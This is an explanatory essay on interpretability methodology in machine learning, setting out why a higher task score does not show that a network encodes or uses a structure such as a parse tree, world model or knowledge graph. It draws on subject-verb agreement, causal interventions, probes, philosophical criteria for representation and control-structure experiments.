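# Correlational and causal evidence in neural networks: why a better score does not show that a model encodes a structure

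## The basics: networks, activations, scores and causal claims

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Engineers fit these constants to data so that the network can perform a task, such as translating text, predicting the next word of a sentence or labelling the object in a photograph. Networks often do better at such tasks when engineers give them a structure, which is an organised set of relations such as the parse tree of a sentence, a graph of facts or a map of a game board. A better score alone does not show that the network encodes the structure or uses it to work out its answers. To find out, researchers have to examine the inside of the network or interfere with it, and terms from the study of causes help them keep track of what each test can show.

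### From words to scores

A language model is a network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The text enters as lists of numbers, one list per word, and passes through a series of layers. Each layer is a function that turns the lists it receives into new lists. If $a^{(0)}$ is the input and $f^{(l)}$ is the function of layer $l$, then $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, and the last result is the output. The numbers computed between the input and the output are the activations. They change with the input text, whereas the weights, which are the constants in each function, do not change after training.

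Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total. One half of the layer, attention, brings in information from other words. The other half transforms each word's list of numbers separately.

A word with 50 activations corresponds to a point in a space of 50 dimensions, and a direction in that space is also a list of 50 numbers. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the products gives the projection, which measures how far the point lies along that direction. In three dimensions, activations of (2, −1, 3) and a direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) give 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. Directions matter because a property of the text can show up in a combination of activations when no single activation tracks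 it. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained a small network to predict whether an upcoming verb would be singular or plural. They then looked for the direction along which the activations for different words varied most. A noun's position along that direction matched whether it was singular or plural almost perfectly, though the training data never labelled nouns as singular or plural.

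Training sets a network's weights, which start out random. The network makes predictions on a large body of examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The loss usually depends only on the outputs, so two networks that produce the same outputs have the same loss even if they work quite differently inside, and reducing the loss does not favour either one.

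A downstream score has the same limitation. It measures how well a model's outputs do on a task, for instance the percentage of test questions answered correctly. Barez and colleagues call studying a model through its inputs and outputs behavioural, and contrast it with mechanistic study, which examines the activations and weights that produce the output.

### The keys to the cabinet

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is "are" because it agrees with the plural noun "keys". "Keys" is the head of the subject, the noun that the rest of the subject phrase depends on. The singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb but doesn't affect its form. A parse tree records the relation between subject and verb as a link between "keys" and "are". Linzen and colleagues used such sentences to test whether a network with no built-in grammar could learn this relation from text.

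Making a verb agree with the nearest noun is a much simpler rule than making it agree with its subject. The two rules give the same verb form for many sentences and different forms for others.

| Sentence so far | Verb if it agrees with the head | Verb if it agrees with the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |
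| The key to the cabinets | is | are |

In the last two rows, the noun in between differs in number from the head. Linguists call such a noun an attractor. To score a language model on the third row, we check whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

The rules seldom give different answers on ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia and trained one version of their network on the nouns alone, in order, without the small words and verbs that reveal the grammar. It still got around 95% right. The version given whole sentences made errors in 0.83% of cases. The gap between the two was largest when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. In those cases the nearest-noun rule was always wrong by definition, the nouns-only versions failed 40% of the time or more, and the full network failed about 6% of the time. An overall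 score of 95% is therefore almost no evidence of which rule a network follows.

These were small networks trained specifically for the task, and their error rates are out of date. However, *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) cites studies from 2018 to 2024 in which language models still did worse when an attractor intervened, and suggests that the models may rely on surface patterns instead of a general rule. These errors are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because people make them too. Bock and Miller found in a 1991 experiment that speakers who have to continue "the key to the cabinets" often produce "are", and *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) takes this finding as its starting point. Such errors are little reason to think that English speakers cannot find a subject, since a system can follow the head rule and still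 suffer interference from a nearby noun.

Real models may also follow neither rule cleanly. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, did better when a noun between the subject and the verb matched the subject in number, as expected, and that adverbs separating them by the same distance did little harm. But GPT-2 also did better with plural subjects than with singular ones in every construction tested, which neither rule predicts.

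### Seeing and doing

Suppose a researcher records one activation, A, while a model processes thousands of sentences, and finds that A is high whenever "are" gets a high probability. A and the output correlate, meaning that they vary together across cases. Perhaps A raises the probability of "are". Or perhaps the word "keys" raises both A and the probability of "are", the latter through a part of the network that does not involve A. "Keys" would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other. Recording more sentences of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same records.

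An intervention can test whether the model uses A. It is a deliberate change to an input, an activation, a weight or the training data, with the rest left as it was. For example, we can set A to a low value while the model processes "The keys to the cabinet", let the later layers compute from the altered value, and see whether "are" becomes less likely. If the later layers don't use A, the probability of "are" will stay the same.

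The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators introduced a notation for this difference. $P(y \mid A = a)$ is the probability of $y$ among the cases where A equals $a$, and $P(y \mid do(A = a))$ is the probability of $y$ when someone sets A to $a$. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) illustrates the first quantity with how often people take aspirin when they have a headache. They probably do so often, so aspirin and headaches appear together in the records, and a naive reader might conclude that aspirin causes headaches. Giving aspirin to people chosen at random would correct the mistake.

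Networks suit this framework unusually well, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, spell out why. A causal model in Pearl's sense has background conditions that come from outside and inner variables that follow from them through fixed functions. For a network the input supplies the background conditions, and the activations and the output follow. The operation $do(Z = z')$ replaces the function that normally computes $Z$ with the constant $z'$ and leaves every other function alone. McGrath and colleagues then measure the effect on the raw score (the logit, from which the network computes the probability) of the word that the network originally ranked first:

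$$\text{effect} = \text{score}(x \mid do(Z = z')) - \text{score}(x).$$

If "are" normally scores 9 and scores 6 under the intervention, the effect is −3. Brain scientists and economists can rarely do anything so exact. Interventions on a network are easy to make but hard to interpret.

### Pearl's ladder

Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds, which he pictures as rungs of a ladder. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to research on how neural networks work internally. Their rule is that evidence from one rung is not enough to justify a claim on the rung above. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests, but a model choosing the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" illustrates the rule equally well.

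The lowest rung is association. For many sentences, we record the activations $h$ of some layer just before the verb and test whether they predict the head's grammatical number, that is, whether $P(\text{plural head} \mid h)$ differs from $P(\text{plural head})$. If they do, the number is decodable from this layer, meaning that a classifier outside the network can extract it. This does not show that the network uses the number in its computation. On ordinary text, the classifier may not even have picked up the head, since the nearest noun often has the same number.

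An experiment on the second rung, intervention, tests whether changing $h$ changes the verb. The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet", replaces $h$ with $\tilde{h}$, the activations that the same layer has for "The key to the cabinet", and compares $P(\text{are} \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with $P(\text{are})$ across a few hundred similar pairs. If the prediction shifts from "are" to "is" on average, changing this layer changes the verb under the conditions of the test. Other parts of the network might produce the same effect, so this result does not show that the layer is *the* agreement mechanism. It also does not cover relative clauses or questions if the researcher did not test them.

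A counterfactual question, on the top rung, is about a single occasion. For example, if the model wrongly preferred "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", we can ask whether it would have preferred "are" if $h$ had been different. Joshi and colleagues write the answer as $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$, the output that the input $x_0$ would have produced if $h$ had been $\tilde{h}$. This answer supports a claim about one run of the network, but doesn't show what the model would do on another sentence.

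Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions is to infer the background conditions from what happened, change the variable, and recompute with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that swapping activations performs only the middle step, so most counterfactual claims about networks are really second-rung results worded as third-rung ones. A fair reply is that, on McGrath and colleagues' account, the input is the only background condition, and the experimenter has it. Rerunning the same sentence with one activation altered would then answer the question exactly, as long as the question is about that activation. The objection still applies when the claim is about the grammatical number of the head noun. Activations taken from another sentence may differ in more than number, so rerunning the network cannot by itself show what the output would have been if only the number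 had changed.

### Necessary and sufficient parts

Barez and colleagues define when a part of a network, such as a layer, a single unit or a direction, is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The part is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active.

Researchers test for necessity by ablation, which means removing the part, typically by overwriting its activations, and measuring how the output changes. A drop in average accuracy shows that the part was necessary for some of the test sentences, though perhaps not for all of them. There are two tests for sufficiency, one much stricter than the other. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a network that models proteins, used the stricter test, which applies the definition literally. It set every component to zero except a chosen few and checked whether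 those few reproduced the behaviour. The more lenient test, which Barez and colleagues describe, starts from an input without the relevant information and copies in the part's activation from an input that has it. For agreement, one would run the model on "The key to the cabinet", insert the part's activation from "The keys to the cabinet", and check whether it predicts "are". Because the rest of the network keeps running, success shows only that the part is enough given the rest of the network, which is less than the definition requires.

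A part can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose two parts each carry the number of the head noun to the output, and either signal alone is enough to make the verb "are". If one part is removed, the other still produces "are", so neither is necessary by the ablation test, even though both carry the signal in every sentence. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that standard experiments on networks will systematically miss such causes because they rely on a theory of causation that has trouble with these cases. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised network, copying in one part can flip a decision even though removing any single part would not.

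A part can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. A language model cannot produce a sensible verb without its final layer, so that layer is necessary for subject-verb agreement, but it is also necessary for everything else the model does.

### Claims that outrun the evidence

Researchers sometimes have evidence for a weaker claim and report it as if it supported a stronger one. For example, a model picks the right verb in 99% of sentences, and a researcher writes that it has learned what a subject is. Or a classifier extracts the grammatical number of the head noun from a layer, and the researcher writes that the model uses it there. The same error can occur with causal evidence. If an engineer adds parse trees to the training data, changes nothing else, and gets a higher score, the engineer can rightly say that adding the trees raised the score. But this intervention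 was on the training data and not directly on the activations, so the higher score does not show that the activations encode the structure in the trees.

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and compared the rung of each method with the rung of the wording. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording above their method, mostly by one rung and in 12.4% of cases by two. This figure is uncertain because a language model did the main scoring, under human oversight, and estimates ranged from 34% to 66% when seven models repeated the exercise with fixed instructions. The study also took wording at face value, so authors who wrote "the circuit" just to name the circuit they were discussing could be counted as claiming that there was no other. Joshi and colleagues therefore present the result as a finding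 about language and warn against reading it as a judgment of the underlying experiments. Their paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, as a third-rung word in its scoring guide and a first-rung word in its checklist for authors.

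## What it can mean to say that a network encodes a structure

Researchers use "encodes" for several different claims, which may explain why Joshi and colleagues classified the word in two ways. The four claims that matter most here involve probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The structure helps the score | The downstream score is higher when engineers supply the structure, or train the network towards it, than when they don't and everything else stays the same. |
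| The structure is decodable | A probe from a family chosen in advance predicts the structure from the activations better than a suitable baseline does. |
| The network uses the structure | Changing the information about the structure in the activations, and nothing else, changes the output through the network's normal computation. |
| The structure is the algorithm that the network implements | Each step of the algorithm corresponds to some part of the activations, and altering that part has the same effects as altering the step. |

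The definition of an algorithm follows *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). Geiger and colleagues require that a system's states map to a computation's states so that the two sequences match, including under interventions. Philosophers once proposed that a system implements a computation if the sequences match under some mapping, but with a free choice of mapping, almost anything would implement almost any computation.

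The stronger claims do not always imply the weaker ones. A noun's number (singular or plural) could be decoded from Linzen and colleagues' network, although nobody had supplied that information in training. A network can also use information that a particular family of probes is too simple to find.

### Where the claims come apart

A structure can raise a network's score without being decodable from its activations. Suppose an engineer runs a parser on every sentence and deletes any phrases between the subject's head noun and the verb, so that the network receives "The keys" instead of "The keys to the cabinet". A network that follows the nearest-noun rule will choose the right verb, and its score will rise because of the parse trees. But no probe could recover the original tree from the activations, because the deleted words never reached the network.

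Information can sometimes be decoded from a network that apparently does not use it, as in networks trained on strings of brackets. In a string such as ([{}]), each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. The depth is the number of brackets open at each point, which in this string is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on such strings. On four harder versions of the task, probes recovered depth with an R² between 0.71 and 0.89. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Removing the directions that the depth probe relied on did not lower the networks' accuracy at closing brackets that had been open for a long time. Blocking the one attention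 link that brings in information from the matching opening bracket lowered that accuracy by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

This does not show that the networks never use depth. To choose the right type of closing bracket, a network needs to know which bracket was opened last, but not how many are open. Depth matters for a different prediction, because at the maximum depth no new bracket can open and the next one has to close. A test of closing brackets alone would miss that use. Sharma and colleagues also found that removing their probes' directions inside the attention computation cut the share of attention on the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. The safer conclusion is that the networks did not need depth where the researchers removed it, for the predictions they scored.

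Researchers can also agree that a network uses a structure and disagree about its algorithm. Networks trained on modular addition learn sums that wrap around, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. They place the numbers on circles, typically several at once. On the simplest circle for a 12-hour clock, 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°. The network receives the numbers only through these points, so its answers must depend on them. But at least two algorithms could use them:

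- The Clock algorithm adds the angles. 240° + 180° = 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.
- The Pizza algorithm adds the two points as vectors. The result lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and each answer has its own line. For 8 + 6 the line is at 30°, and 1 + 1 gives a point on the same line, on the other side of the centre.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks implement the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm, or sometimes something more complex, depending on details such as their width. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded two of the original networks, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza, and found that both contain the flat disc that adding vectors produces. They conclude that the two kinds of network run the same algorithm. But their evidence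 is mostly about the shape of the activations, which is weaker evidence than a match under interventions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a shared algorithm, but describes it more abstractly, as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem (a way to identify a number from its remainders), and accepts that the networks differ in detail. Whether two networks run "the same algorithm" depends partly on how detailed a description we want.

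### Information, usefulness, format and use

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. They separate four aspects of an internal state:

- Information: the state depends statistically on some feature of the world.
- Usefulness: the information is relevant to the system's goals.
- Usable format: other parts of the system could process the information in the form it takes.
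- Actual use: the state has a causal effect on what happens downstream.

For a rat looking for food in a maze, information about wall texture is normally useless, however easy it is to decode, but it becomes useful if the rat needs to climb out. Signals leaving the retina, by contrast, carry information about which object is in view. This information is useful for many tasks, but the brain must process it much further before a simple decoder could extract it.

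Decodability depends on both information and its format, and choosing a probe means assuming which formats the network can handle. Usefulness matches none of the four claims in the table. In particular, information can be useful without improving the score. For example, the number of the head noun is relevant to choosing a verb, but supplying it adds nothing if the network has already computed it.

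Even when a network uses a state, it can be unclear what that state represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and controls how the frog catches prey. As Baker and colleagues point out, researchers still debate whether the region represents food or just small moving objects. The same problem arises in language models. If changing the activations along some direction turns the model's "are" into "is", that direction might represent the number of the subject or the form of the verb that the model is about to produce.

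### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Philosophers often add that a representation must be able to be mistaken. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this idea into one of three criteria for when activations represent a property, each with a test:

- Information: the activations bear information about the property. The test is whether a probe can predict it on new inputs.
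- Use: the network uses this information to perform a task. The test is to reduce the information, leave everything else alone, and see whether performance falls in the expected way.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong. An error shows up if correcting the information improves the output.

An intervention is evidence that a model uses a structure only if it changes the output in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% after "The man with the children", and we remove the information about whether the subject is singular. If the model now splits its probability evenly between "is" and "are", that is evidence that it used that information. If it switches to "was", performance has also fallen, but the intervention has probably damaged information about tense.

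To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, an early Google language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to mark the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Harding presents the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

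Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts criteria close to the information and use criteria but rejects the one about misrepresentation. The rationale for that criterion was that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. Yetman replies that a representation alone explains neither. A driver who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will keep getting lost, and a map that is accurate only for the highways will work well for someone who stays on them.

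These examples weaken the reason for the criterion more than the criterion itself. Harding only requires that error be possible, and the highway map meets that requirement because it is wrong about the side streets. Dropping the criterion would also make it harder to identify errors. Suppose the activation along some direction is high when the head noun is plural, but also when a singular head is followed by a plural attractor, and the model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If states can be wrong, we can say that the direction represents the number of the head and misrepresented it here, and we can test this by correcting the activation. Otherwise, we could say that the direction represents "plural head or plural attractor" and was correct here too. Yetman partly answers this by tying a state's content to the robust behaviour it supports. But deciding which behaviour counts requires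 a view about what the model is supposed to do, which is also what makes it possible to call something an error.

### World models

When the structure is a game board or a map, researchers often call it a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a definition. Let $w$ be a state of the world, such as a position in a game, and let $\alpha$ be the process that turns it into the network's input, such as a list of moves. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns this input into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, $g$ and $\varphi$, such that

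$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

Here $\varphi$ maps the world to a simplified description of it, and $g$ maps the activations to such a description. The two descriptions must agree, at least approximately.

The picture is meant to be a homomorphic image of the process that produced the data, meaning a simplified copy that preserves how the process works. Suppose a counter moves around a ring of 12 squares numbered 0 to 11, and we record only whether its square is even or odd. Three steps from square 4 lead to square 7, which is odd. We can predict this from the record alone, because an odd number of steps from an even square always ends on an odd one. We can make such a prediction for every square and every move, so the even/odd record is a homomorphic image of the game. Recording only whether the counter is below square 6 would not give a homomorphic image. Three steps lead from 1 to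 4 and from 4 to 7, so knowing that the counter started below 6 is not enough to predict whether it ends below 6.

The formal definition is weaker than this idea because it requires only that the activations match the current state. Li and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the network can work out the effects of moves.

Both functions must be simple because the definition would otherwise exclude almost nothing. Suppose the activations are a copy of the list of moves. A complicated $g$ could replay the moves to find the counter, but then $g$ would be computing the position itself, and we would learn only that the network had kept its input. If $\varphi$ could be anything, we could choose any function of the activations and call the result a model of the world. Li and colleagues therefore fix the permitted functions in advance. For $g$ these are often linear functions (weighted sums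 of the activations), and for $\varphi$ they may be functions that people can understand.

A perfect score does not show that a network has a world model in this sense. A program could predict every board in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, without containing anything we would call a model of the game.

### Three hard cases

Some properties are already present in the input. For instance, if the last word is "cabinets", a probe on almost any layer can detect that the word is plural. By Harding's criteria, the network can still represent this property if the network uses it. Li and colleagues would not call this a learned model, because they reserve that term for cases where no similarly simple function of the input gives the same result.

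It is often hard to tell how much the input already contains. Earlier researchers had used probes to recover the latitude and longitude of places from Meta's language model Llama 2. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear with. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with about 0.87 for the smallest Llama 2 model. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79. So a probe can recover a rough map of the world from word associations alone. Llama 2 may still have something better, and Barenholtz does not claim otherwise. Half of the Llama 2 predictions were within about 760 km of the right location, compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia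 vectors.

A model can also store information that it needs only for another task. After processing "The keys", it may store the fact that keys are usually made of metal. Removing this information should not affect the choice between "is" and "are", but it could affect predictions a few words later. Harding would say that the model represents this property for one task and not for the other. Yetman objects to tying representations to single tasks, since one map of Toronto explains how someone can get between any two points in the city. On either view, if removing information has no effect on one task, that does not show that the model never uses it.

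A network may also use a structure on only some inputs. Li and colleagues call this a local world model, and suspect that it is the most we can hope for in general-purpose systems. They mention a network trained on the board game Othello. Later studies found that this network combines a model of the board with unreliable shortcuts. Averages can hide such cases. If removing information about the subject's grammatical number lowers accuracy by 40 points on a tenth of sentences and has no effect on the rest, the average drop is only 4 points. Harding avoids this problem by defining use separately for each input, so researchers look for an effect where they have reason to expect one.

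### When carrying information is enough

On the most permissive view that Baker and colleagues describe, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not anything uses that information. Many machine learning researchers talk this way, and for some purposes they are right to, because it lets them compare layers or ask how much irrelevant detail a layer keeps without first settling what a representation is.

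Whether a network uses the information in its activations also doesn't matter when someone else will be reading them. An engineer who adapts a trained network to a new task needs the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network used it. A security system could identify people by patterns in their brain activity, whatever those patterns do in the brain. Devices that let people control a robotic arm through brain signals are a less clear example. The signals don't need to drive any muscles, but experiments on monkeys suggest that the patterns that work best are largely those already well established, presumably because the brain uses them.

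The permissive view becomes a problem when researchers ask how a network reaches its answers. It implies that heart rate represents excitement and that green leaves represent past sunlight. It also cannot explain what a network's layers achieve, because processing an input adds no information about the world beyond what the input and the network already contain. A layer that merely copied a sentence's words would carry as much information about the sentence's parse tree as the words do. In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues held at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some researchers said they think of representations in terms of causal use but publish claims only about usable information, and nobody reported doing the reverse.

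## What a better score shows, and what else could explain it

Of the four claims, the easiest to test is that a structure helps the score. The argument from there to a claim about the inside of the network goes roughly like this:

1. A model that receives the structure S scores higher than a model that does not.
2. The two models differ only in S.
3. So S caused the gain.
4. A model can gain from S only by learning S.
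5. So the model has learned S.

The reasoning is valid, but each of its three premises (1, 2 and 4) can be false.

### Luck, side effects and simpler rules

The higher score may be luck. A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order of its training examples, so the same network trained with another seed will get a slightly different score. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) trained software on hospital records to choose treatments for sepsis. With one seed, adding a medical knowledge graph (a set of facts about how things are related) seemed to raise or lower the estimated value of the treatments, depending on how the software received it. Over five seeds, the averages were 8.87 and 8.79 with the graph and 8.83 without it. These differences were much smaller than the margins of error, which were almost 0.3.

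The two models also rarely differ only in S, because adding a structure tends to change other things:

- Parameters: the network may need extra layers to read the structure, and those layers could help on their own.
- Computation: a sentence with brackets around its phrases is longer, so the network performs more steps before it answers.
- Regularisation: this is anything that stops a network from fitting accidents of its training data. Letting each input interact with only a few others can have this effect even if someone picks those few at random.
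- Selection: suppose an engineer builds a graph of the 100 genes that best predict a diagnosis, and compares the result with a model that gets all 20,000 genes. The choice of genes already carries information about the answers, whatever the links between them are.
- Leaks: the structure may contain part of the answer.

Even if S did cause the gain, the model may have learned something simpler. If the verb agrees with the nearest noun in 95% of test sentences, the nearest-noun rule scores 95%. If training with parse trees raises the score to 97%, the model could have gained the extra two points without a tree, by learning to skip any noun that follows "to", which is enough for "The keys to the cabinet". The rule "agree with the first noun" could even score 100% if the test had no sentences like "The cabinet's keys are on the table". Some image benchmarks have a similar weakness, since models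 can answer many of the questions without the image.

### Control structures

Researchers can test for most of these side effects with a control structure, a random or trivial structure of the same size that they put in place of the real one. If C is the control, the gain from S splits into two parts:

$$\text{score}(S) - \text{score}(\text{nothing}) = [\text{score}(S) - \text{score}(C)] + [\text{score}(C) - \text{score}(\text{nothing})]$$

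The second bracket is the model's gain from having any structure of that size, including the extra parameters and computation. Only the first bracket is evidence that the content of S matters, so the right comparison is between S and the control.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer trains a network five times without trees, five times with random trees and five times with real parse trees.

| Seed | No tree | Random tree | Real parse tree |
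|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 73.9 |
| 2 | 71.3 | 74.2 | 74.6 |
| 3 | 69.4 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.1 |
| 5 | 70.4 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Average | 70.4 | 73.2 | 74.0 |

Real trees beat no trees by 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 4.8. Random trees also beat no trees, by 2.8 points, so the first comparison alone would overstate the gain from syntax. Real trees beat random trees by only 0.8 points, with an interval of about −0.5 to 2.1. That difference could easily be chance, but it could also be a real effect of up to two points, and five seeds are too few to tell. With 20 seeds per condition and the same averages and spread, the interval would shrink to about 0.2 to 1.4, which would be fair evidence that the content of the trees helps a little.

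The result also depends on which control the engineer chooses, because each one preserves different features of the real structure.

| Control | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial tree, such as one that always splits a sentence in half | The words and their order | Which words form phrases, and how deep the tree is |
| Random graph of equal density | The share of possible links that are present | Which items have links, and how many each one has |
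| Degree-preserving shuffle | The number of links that each item has | Which items they lead to |
| Shuffled mapping | The whole shape of the graph | Which item sits at which point in it |

### Parse trees

Several early studies used networks that turn a sentence into a single list of numbers by merging neighbouring words and phrases in the order given by a tree. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, tested such networks on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy was 68.2% with trees from a standard parser, 68.0% with random trees, and 69.1% for an ordinary network that processed the words in order. A network that learned its own trees scored highest, at 69.5%. Its trees changed dramatically from one training run to the next and matched standard parse trees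 about as often as chance would predict, so the higher score does not show that it had found a better grammar.

All the tree networks in this comparison had an extra layer that read the sentence in both directions before any merging. Without that layer, networks using the parser's trees scored 67.6%, and those using random trees scored 66.2%. Perhaps the extra layer had been supplying information that a bad tree left out.

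*On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) compared trees on ten tasks, from sorting news stories by topic to translation, averaging five runs of each. Trivial trees did about as well as parse trees or better on all ten. The largest gap was when the network had to reproduce a sentence it had just read. Right-branching trees, such as "(Write (an (essay quickly)))", scored 80.4 on a measure of overlap with the original, compared with 72.9 for parse trees.

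Shi and colleagues explain this by the order of merging. In a right-branching tree, the first word joins at the last merge, so it passes through the fewest steps on the way to the final list of numbers. A network that writes from left to right depends most on the first words, because an early mistake spoils what comes after. The number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation, since left-branching trees use equally many and mostly did worse than balanced ones.

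A control structure can have advantages of its own. If it scores as well as the real structure, the gain is possible without the real one, but the network may still use the real structure when it is available.

By 2022 researchers were adding linguistic structure to models already trained on large amounts of text. In *An Empirical Revisiting of Linguistic Knowledge Fusion in Language Understanding Tasks*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) took one such model, RoBERTa, and added layers that pass information between words along the links of a graph. The average score on eight language tasks rose from 86.3 to 86.6 with parse trees, 87.1 with balanced trees, 87.0 with graphs of each sentence's meaning, and 87.2 with chains that only linked neighbouring words.

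Yu and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain. The meaning graphs had raised RoBERTa's score on a test of whether sentences are grammatical from 63.1 to 64.8. Removing the graph layers and simply combining the activations of all the words kept most of the gain, with a score of 64.5. Replacing the graph layers with ordinary transformer layers gave 64.8 again. They conclude that the improvement came largely from extra features and interactions between them, and they recommend trivial graphs as a standard baseline.

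More recently, Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on sentences with their parse trees written in as brackets, so that the models learned to predict the brackets along with the words. They then tested the models on sentences built to depend on syntax, and the models had to supply their own brackets. A model trained without trees scored 64.1, and one trained with real trees scored 73.1. To check whether longer sequences and extra computation explained the gain, they trained two more models on trivial trees, which scored 54.2 and 42.5. Real trees beat the better of these controls by 18.9 points, about twice their lead over no trees, so a comparison with only the model without trees would have understated how much the content of the trees matters.

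Unlike the real trees, the trivial trees split every phrase in two. This difference is unlikely to explain the better score, because a version whose real trees also split every phrase in two scored higher still, at 78.1. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because when Zhao and colleagues trained a related model with three seeds, its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3. But another version, with real trees in a different notation, scored 36.0, below both controls. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it never learned to predict where phrases begin. A low score can therefore mean that the network could not handle the format, so it is weak evidence about whether the structure would be useful.

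The result also depends on the choice of score. The model without trees predicted ordinary text better than the one with real trees, with a perplexity of 17.3 against 20.0 (lower is better). This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trees, because the method gives only an upper bound on perplexity for models that use them. The trees also helped models summarise news articles, but those models received an outside parser's trees for the article and the plain model did not. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this extra information could explain the gain.

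The most likely reason real trees did better in 2025 and not before is that Zhao and colleagues tested their models on sentences that require syntax, which sorting news by topic hardly does. Their models also had to predict the trees during training, while the earlier networks only received them.

### Knowledge graphs

*KnowsTFM* (Koloski, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied small transformers that make predictions from tables. The rows were tissue samples from 42 cancer datasets, the columns were the activity levels of 100 genes, and the task was to classify each sample. Attention in these networks lets each column use information from other columns. In one layer, the researchers restricted attention so that each gene could draw only on genes connected to it in a biomedical knowledge graph, for instance through a shared disease. In later layers, the graph encouraged this without requiring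 it.

| How the researchers adapted the networks | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 0.742 |
| Training a small set of added weights, no graph | 0.752 |
| The same, with a random graph of equal density | 0.767 |
| The same, with the real graph | 0.768 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class. The training method accounts for 0.010 of the total gain of 0.026, the random graph for 0.015 and the graph's biological content for 0.001. The random and biological graphs were statistically tied, both here and with three other selections of genes. Koloski and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from the sparse pattern of attention, and that the graph's meaning makes a small contribution at most.

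They warn that this does not fully separate the graph from the biology. In the main experiment, half of the genes were those that best predicted the labels in the training data, so even a random graph connected many relevant genes. But the real and random graphs still scored about the same (0.684 and 0.681) when all 100 genes were picked at random, so selection cannot be the whole explanation. They leave a shuffled-mapping control for future work.

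A correct structure may add almost nothing to the score. Koloski and colleagues also used three small datasets with known generating graphs. For one network, the true graph scored 0.701 and a random graph scored 0.694. For another, the true graph scored 0.708 and a random graph scored 0.705.

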